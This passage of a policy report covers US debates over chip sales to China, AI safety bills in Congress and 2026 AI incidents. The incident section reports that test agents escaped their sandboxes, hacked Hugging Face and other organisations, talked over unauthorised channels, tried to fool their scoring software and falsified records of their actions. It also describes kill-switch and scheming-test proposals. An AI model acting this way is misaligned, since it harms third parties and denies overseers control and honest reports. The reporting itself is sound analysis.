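Sacks, Lutnick and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China would have AI chips whatever the United States did. If Chinese developers could not buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. That would give those companies guaranteed customers, money for research and engineers' advice about what to fix. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and called the controls a failure.

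Supporters also argue that selling chips to China keeps its engineers using CUDA, Nvidia's system for controlling its chips. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, and moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. On this view, each year that Chinese engineers stay on CUDA makes Huawei's alternative less attractive to them and to customers in other countries. In July 2025, Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

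Sales also bring in money that American companies can spend on designing the next chip. The United States keeps its best chips for itself and sells only older ones, which it can stop supplying if relations deteriorate. According to Khawam, Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would give Washington leverage, than to push China into building its own.

These arguments rest on the assumptions that American chips would replace Chinese ones and that China would let itself become dependent on them. The second assumption is doubtful because the Chinese government saw Washington ban a chip in April and offer it again in July.

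### The case for denial

Supporters of denying China advanced chips start from the premise that computing power limits what its developers can do. In testimony that Khawam quotes, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips, partly because export controls deny them the most advanced manufacturing machines. An imported chip therefore mostly adds to China's computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip.

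The politicians who favour denial then emphasise different dangers:

- **Military use.** Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies", the Pentagon's term for firms on its list. Chips sold for an online shop can also help design weapons or analyse intelligence.
- **The race itself.** Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, expects the winner of the AI race to "determine the future of global military superiority", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Moolenaar called advanced chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).
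- **Supply at home.** Banks and Warren argued that American companies should not have to wait for chips while Nvidia sells to China. Nvidia and its competitors share limited manufacturing capacity, mostly at TSMC in Taiwan.
- **Diversion.** Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who had fought to restore the ZTE ban in 2018, wanted chips to report where they are, since a licence achieves little if smugglers can avoid it.

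Warner put more weight on process. He thought a national security control loses its meaning once companies can pay to have it lifted, an objection that would apply even to a fairly harmless chip.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His reasons overlap with Mast's, but he also worries about keeping the technology under control. A country with a comfortable lead can stop and test a dangerous model, whereas one with a rival close behind may feel unable to. Khawam points out that Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with Chinese developers who would benefit from better hardware. Nvidia has the opposite interest.

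### What Chinese output and statements suggest

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The January 2026 cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Khawam estimates that this was roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, which implies expected domestic production of about 450,000 H200-equivalents.

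With those numbers, if China bought the maximum and still used every chip it made, its new supply for the year would be about 1.35 million chips, three times what it would have had alone. If imports completely replaced domestic chips, China would still get 900,000, twice as many as without imports. On these estimates, buying the full cap would help Chinese AI a lot in the short run, even if supporters of sales are right that imports would replace domestic chips.

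A supporter of selling can accept the arithmetic but reply that it covers only one year, and that a weaker Huawei in 2032 might justify a stronger Alibaba in 2026. That trade makes sense if AI progress is slow and market share matters for decades, but not if the next few years are decisive, as Amodei thinks. The dispute over chips is therefore partly a disagreement about how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and Sacks's doubts about a rapid takeoff fit well with his wish to sell.

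Chinese developers have said fairly openly that a lack of advanced chips holds them back, which supports the case for refusing to sell them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Alibaba's leading AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, and named the shortage of computing power as the main reason. Pottinger quoted another Chinese scientist who thought the gap with the United States "might even be widening".

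They might be exaggerating, since blaming chips can help a company seek government support and excuse a weaker model. Pottinger also chose quotations that suited his argument. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had an incentive to overstate his chips' quality, conceded in June 2025 that Huawei's best chip was a generation behind American ones and that the company made up for it by linking many together.

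The seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. Chinese developers stayed that close despite more than three years of controls, which a critic can take as proof that the controls don't work. A supporter can reply that the gap might have closed without them. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and learned from American models, so the average is weak evidence of what strictly denying them chips would have achieved.

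### Beijing's reluctance to buy

The Chinese government has undermined the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. When the H20 became available again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden security weaknesses, citing proposals in Congress to add location tracking. Officials then told Chinese companies not to buy it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

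Beijing hesitated over the H200 as well. It told large technology companies to pause their orders and later gave some of them conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips too. That condition weakens the argument for selling, because imports do much less to deprive Huawei of customers if the importers must also buy from Huawei. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

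Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. If Beijing was going to build a rival industry anyway, the controls could hardly be the only cause. But Sacks could take some reassurance from China's reluctance, because it would buy too few chips for American sales to give it a decisive advantage.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the refusals were "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The growth in sales by October 2026 fits his view, although $2.4 billion is still small compared with the millions of chips Chinese companies had said they wanted. On the evidence to that date, the promised dependence had not appeared. The flood of American hardware that Mast and Moolenaar feared had not appeared either, largely because Beijing did not allow it.

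### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Main vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Give American buyers first access to advanced chips | Senate, 77–20, as part of the 2025 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R), Crockett (D) | Extend export controls to chips used over the internet | House, 369–22 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R) in the House; Banks (R) and Warren (D) in the Senate | Ban sales of the best chips and let Congress review others | House committee, 42–2 |
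| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R) in the House; Cotton (R) in the Senate | Make companies check where chips go | House committee, 42–0 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rounds (R), Warner (D) | Reward people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate, May 2026 |

**GAIN AI** came closest to becoming law. Banks and Warren offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill in September 2025, and it was in the text that the Senate passed 77–20 in October. That vote was on the whole bill, so it does not measure support for chip limits. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, and the administration argued that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according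 to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

The House version of the defence bill had never included GAIN AI, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) attributed the omission to Nvidia's lobbying, while Khawam credits both Nvidia and the White House. Trump approved H200 sales to China within days. Banks later said that the administration's January licensing rule had adopted GAIN AI's core principles.

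The **Remote Access Security Act** dealt with the rental of chips through the cloud, a gap in export controls left over from the Biden years. The gap exists because the Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, proposed letting the department require licenses for such access and punish violations. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 51–0 in April 2025 and the full House on 12 January 2026.

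Democrats voted 202–0 in favour of the bill and Republicans 167–22, a gap in support of about 12 points, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). Some of the 22 may have had reasons unrelated to chips, since more than 40 Republicans voted against each of two unrelated trade bills that evening. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where no powerful figure publicly opposed it, but it did not receive a vote.

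The AI OVERWATCH bill was the most direct challenge to Trump. Mast introduced it on 19 December 2025, eleven days after the H200 decision, and modelled it on the law for arms sales. In the version his committee approved, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing a chip like the H200 for China, and Congress could block the sale by passing a resolution. The bill would prohibit sales of stronger chips such as Blackwell outright. It would also cover new chips designed to fall just under the threshold for that ban, and cancel licences already granted.

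The review procedure would give Congress little power to stop sales, because a president can veto the resolution. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms-sales law and none has blocked a sale. The outright ban on Blackwell would be a stronger limit than the review procedure, which would mainly make the administration defend each sale in public.

Sacks shared a post on X that described the bill as an attack on the president's authority, and added "Correct". Within two days, about a dozen conservative influencers criticised the bill in very similar words, and two of their posts contained the same typo. Some tried to make the bill a partisan issue, which it had not been, by presenting it as a Democratic plan that would let Hakeem Jeffries decide on chip sales. Mast blamed Huang's "paid minions", but Nvidia never confirmed any connection to the posts,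 and no investigation has shown who, if anyone, paid for them.

The committee wasn't persuaded and approved the bill on 21 January 2026, with every Democrat present in favour. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the only dissenters were Republicans Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky, who voted no, and Darrell Issa of California, who voted present. "Why wouldn't we want to know what the AI arms dealers want to sell?" Mast asked. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to go further and had his own bill to ban H200 sales.

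Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who helps decide what reaches the floor, had not taken a position. In July Banks got a version into the Senate's next defence bill, with an 18-month ban on the best chips and a requirement for the Commerce Department to certify that other sales would not reduce American supply. He said it reinforced Trump's own policy, which made it easier for Republicans to support. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Democrats blocked it over Trump's military action against Iran and the overall level of spending. This also held up the chip measure, which Warren, a fellow Democrat, supported.

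The **Chip Security Act** met more resistance from industry than from politicians. Its supporters wanted a way to confirm that a chip was still where the buyer said it was, for example by having it send a signal when it came online. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said the company never put this in writing.

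The milder version that passed committee in late March did not require companies to install location trackers or remote off-switches, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. Even Republicans who had voted against AI OVERWATCH could accept this version. In the autumn, its supporters were still trying to attach it to the defence bill.

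The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. It would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports. This would help enforce existing export limits, but it wouldn't restrict what Trump could license.

Margins like the 42–2 committee vote would be enough to override a veto if repeated in both chambers. But Republican leaders could prevent that by not scheduling a vote, and a sponsor's best alternative was to add the limits to the defence bill, where unrelated disputes could defeat them. Voting for limits also let Democrats criticise Trump, but that can't have been their only reason, because most of them had also backed Biden's controls.

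### Opposing rules at home and sales abroad

A Republican who cares mainly about America's lead over China can consistently oppose safety rules for OpenAI and want to keep H200 chips out of China, if he believes that rules at home slow the United States while export controls slow China. Lau and colleagues reported that Speaker Mike Johnson, who had backed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, supported adding chip limits to the defence bill in November 2026.

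Sacks opposed both heavy domestic rules and the chip bills. Those positions can also be consistent if winning the race means supplying most of the world's AI, since every sale then counts as progress. Johnson and Sacks both apply the race argument to domestic policy but disagree about the race's goal.

The reverse position, strict rules at home and relaxed exports, is rarer in Congress but easy to argue for. Someone may fear most that an American laboratory will lose control of a system it is building now. Compulsory tests might reduce that risk, but banning chip sales to Alibaba would not. If the same person thinks lasting safety requires a deal with Beijing, they may also see chip bans as a provocation that makes the deal less likely. They would still have to explain why giving more computing power to Chinese developers, who could also lose control of a system, would not add to the danger.

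Hawley and Warren want to restrict both AI development and chip sales to China. Warren treats these as separate questions. When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, Warren said that she wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. She also said that she had not met a single American of either party, whatever their view of AI regulation, who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had just said that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it.

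## 2026: AI incidents, warnings from the laboratories and the parties' replies

In July 2026, while Congress argued about who could buy American chips, American laboratories began to disclose that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Until then, politicians had mostly discussed loss of control as a forecast. In September, the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace.

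By that spring the most capable models were good enough at hacking that the Trump administration wanted to examine new ones. Roll Call reported that Trump had signed an order shortly before 4 June setting up reviews of frontier models by federal agencies. As in 2025, developers could decide whether to cooperate.

### Agents that left their test environments

In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI later said the models had also broken into accounts on four other public services, though it found no wider effects there.

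METR published an outside assessment on 26 August. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents had been trying to fool the software that scored them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents also falsified records of their actions, though METR found this only on a small scale.

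The incident looks much like Jack Clark's story of the boat that crashed in circles to collect points, except that this time the victim was another company. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and it was now harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests, so the agents were there to hack. The known damage was also far below what most bills call catastrophic.

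Developers other than OpenAI were also affected. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and got into the systems of three real organisations, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test gave the model internet access. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

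### From a resignation to a call to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. He also said he had resigned partly because the developers sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

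Other employees spoke up too. Josh Hawley wrote in a letter to OpenAI that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. These estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. But it was harder to argue that the warnings were only corporate marketing, because Coxon had given up his job to criticise the companies.

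On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged developers to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI-related shares fell worldwide when markets opened the following Monday.

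Amodei was poorly placed to persuade Republicans. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls him a "MAGA bogeyman", and Trump's advisers had spent a year accusing his company of fearmongering. If Amodei had been alone, Republicans might have taken his essay as a party cue and disbelieved it. But Musk, who had backed Trump in 2024, agreed with him, which made the cue less clear.

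### What the Republican leadership answered

Trump first responded on 13 September by blaming "a lot of negative forces" for the warnings, Basu reported. The next day he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. By grouping AI risk with familiar Republican grievances, he gave his supporters a very clear party cue.

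In the same post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks and other investors instead suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to protect themselves from competitors. The two suspicions are hard to reconcile, because if the rules would ruin the companies that asked for them, that would be evidence that their leaders were sincere.

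Trump also claimed in a post that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Since 2023, however, China had required its companies to pass security assessments before offering chatbots to the public.

The better argument in Trump's posts was that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Prosecutors can charge people with hacking, but hacking laws generally require that somebody acted on purpose, which is hard to show when agents went beyond what their developers asked. Those laws also apply after the damage, and no general federal law required OpenAI to test its agents, let outsiders examine them or report what happened.

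Mike Johnson thought the fears of human extinction were overstated. Like Sacks, he said laboratories worried about the pace could slow down by themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", he told reporters on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". That is a serious objection to a pause, but most of the bills before Congress did not propose one. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and suggested a summit with Trump, congressional leaders and the laboratories first. The House then went into recess until after the election.

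### Republicans who took the warnings more seriously

Several Republicans openly disagreed with Trump about the danger. Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules in "a kind of Manhattan Project", after which Congress could turn some of them into law. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Senate candidate whom Amodei had persuaded, went further and wanted development to slow so that government could catch up. Michigan is a swing state, so he may also have been thinking of voters.

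Hawley opened an investigation and, in a letter to Altman dated 9 September, asked for documents by 1 October and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". His most serious accusation was that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR's assessment did not settle this. It mostly covered one week in July, did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, and did not establish when the company found out. METR did note that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so it is fair to ask whether OpenAI knew.

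OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. That reporting supports Hawley's suspicion in general but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI watched the attack and let it continue.

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked about a "berserk wing" of the AI community in 2023, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch that the company would control. Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the bill.

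Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. Paul had also opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, so he probably objected more out of distrust of federal mandates than enthusiasm for AI.

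### Democrats, from safety reviews to a ban

Democrats agreed more on the urgency of AI than on what to do about it. Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of House Democrats to discuss it, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Democrats' proposals differed mainly in how much each assumed the government already knew.

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models. The request needed no new law, so OpenAI could comply quickly, but it could also refuse. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan Senate select committee with subpoena power, which could force companies to produce documents and witnesses. Both senators wanted more information before deciding how strict the rules should be.

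Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled its text on 23 September, the same day AI executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

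The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as defining in two alternative ways. A system would count if it exceeded human cognitive performance "across most domains", or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. The rest of the plan has several parts:

- **A pause.** Development of advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
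- **Approval.** Developers would then submit plans to the department before building a system, and would need its permission before releasing one to the public.
- **Early signs.** The ban would extend to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A court could dissolve a company, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".
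- **Other countries.** The government would seek international agreements on a ban and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

The clause on early signs may be the most far-reaching. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about its use in medicine. But existing models had already deceived people in experiments, and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records. If a court interpreted the ability to deceive literally, the ban could cover models already on the market. The temporary pause could also be long, because work could not resume until Congress had funded a new department and the department had written its rules.

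Some employees of AI companies supported the ban in a personal capacity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher in OpenAI's safety division and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also wanted strong rules, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill had no Republican sponsor and no realistic chance of passing a Republican Congress.

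Trump took the opposite position, though partly by changing the vocabulary. "We will only encourage superintelligence", he told the United Nations on 22 September, explaining that he preferred "super" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the new term for all AI where the law allowed. When Casar accused him of encouraging superintelligence, Casar meant a system that could escape human control, while Trump seems to have used the word for the whole industry.

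### The bipartisan bills

Most of the other main proposals had sponsors from both parties. The proposals differed in what developers would have to do, which department would be in charge, and who could stop a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Position by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | No floor vote a year after introduction |
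| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety frameworks and outside audits | In House committees |
| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), working with Cruz (R) | Reasonable care, checked by government auditors | Talks at a standstill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Ability to shut models down | No floor vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Kill switch controlled by the company | Blocked by Paul (R) |
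| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Text published, no bill number |

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill first, in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a classified testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, if officials asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Companies that refused could not release their models, and those that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

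The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release a system that had done badly, so the programme is weaker than the licensing body Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. It would mainly produce evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

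The bill also deals more directly with existential risk than most. Its tests would check for "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives the people who build or run it, and for loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to include a model that deviates from its developers' rules. The behavior of OpenAI's agents would almost certainly have met that definition. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the Sanders–Casar ban does, requiring a system to combine long periods of independent work, human-level ability in most tasks and a capacity to change itself in ways that could evade control. Although the bill's sponsor is a conservative Republican, it would require the department, if such a system seemed likely, to propose ways of preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

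In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted "a little more process around it". The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Cruz, who was negotiating a different bill.

The **FRONTIER Act** came from a broader draft that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the new version in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists co-sponsors including the Republicans Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida and the Democrat Scott Peters of California.

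Frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework that addresses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Independent verifiers licensed by the government would assess the largest companies. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the threshold for those companies is $5 billion in revenue, and catastrophic risk means harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, receive incident reports, and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks.

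The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill therefore gives the government an emergency power that Hawley and Blumenthal's does not, but it does not require routine approval of every model. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), developers would have to treat a loss of control as a critical safety incident. Deception by a model would count only if it occurred outside a designed test and materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests is sensible, since researchers often provoke deception on purpose. But the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so officials would have to decide where a test ends.

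Obernolte and Trahan promoted the bill in slightly different ways. Obernolte's office quoted him on "clear rules of the road" and American leadership, while Trahan stressed confidence that companies were developing the most powerful models responsibly. Jeffries cited her work as an example of what Democrats were doing. Some Democrats and safety groups disliked the bill's limits on state laws, and by mid-September no bill had enough support to move forward.

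**John Thune and Amy Klobuchar** were revising a 2023 AI bill that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. Their proposal had the best-placed sponsor, because Thune was the Senate majority leader. The version under discussion in September would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test the products. Negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and companies would be able to challenge the decision.

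The duty of care resembles the one in SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and leaves the same uncertainty about what counts as reasonable. Auditors would help by producing evidence before an accident, and judges would make it harder for a president to block a company's model for political reasons. Thune argued that Congress could set such guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". He therefore shared the aim of beating China but disagreed that any new rule would prevent it.

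The Senate talks nevertheless stalled. OpenAI was their strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The draft would also have blocked state laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

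Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on 23 July. It would require developers to keep a way to suspend their systems or cut off users, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy's bill left that decision to the company. The difference matters if Hawley is right about OpenAI, because a switch does little good when the company controlling it knows about a problem and carries on. Neither bill would help much if nobody noticed the problem.

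New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler announced a narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do.

### The White House accord

The administration's own answer came on 29 September, when Trump and the representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

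1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. A company team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord also directs companies to make sure their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways, the problem that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Trump signed it two weeks after calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. His administration took a similar approach in 2025, when its Action Plan treated misuse as a serious problem while Sacks dismissed the predictions of doom.

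Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, and the public might never learn what the auditor found.

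On paper, the accord is close to the FRONTIER Act. Both rely on internal controls and outside checks, and neither requires companies to get routine permission to release a model. Under the Act, though, the government would license the auditors, receive incident reports and be able to suspend a dangerous project. The accord leaves those decisions to the companies, although it allows that Congress might eventually write its measures into law. Sacks treated the accord as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

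For many members of Congress, the events of 2026 moved the argument from whether the danger was real to what the government should do about it. Kennedy and Lieu both wanted a kill switch, and Hawley and Blumenthal both wanted compulsory tests. But the evidence is mostly statements and sponsorships, which require little of members, and the Senate never held a recorded vote that would have shown how many Republicans agreed with Hawley. The gap between Trump and the Democratic leadership probably widened. Trump had gone from ignoring existential risk in his 2025 order to calling it a hoax, while Jeffries was asking his members what Congress should do.

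Solender suggested that the parties can still legislate together in a crisis, and cited the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because President Biden wanted all three laws. In September 2026, supporters of an AI law needed 60 Senate votes for a bill that Trump had suggested he would not sign.

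## What Republican and Democratic voters say, 2021 to 2026

*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents in a September 2026 POLITICO Poll said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, an idea Trump called a hoax that month. A majority that large almost certainly included many of his voters.

Polls on AI mix up four questions: whether the technology is dangerous, whether government should act, whom people trust to act, and whether falling behind China would be worse. Republicans and Democrats are closest on whether AI is dangerous. On the other three questions, the party gap ranges from zero to 65 points, depending on what the pollster asks.

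### The polls and who paid for them

Some of these polls deserve more weight than others. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of joining (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people, which makes it the best guide to how opinions have changed. Fox News draws registered voters at random from a national voter file, and a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run the poll together (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*).

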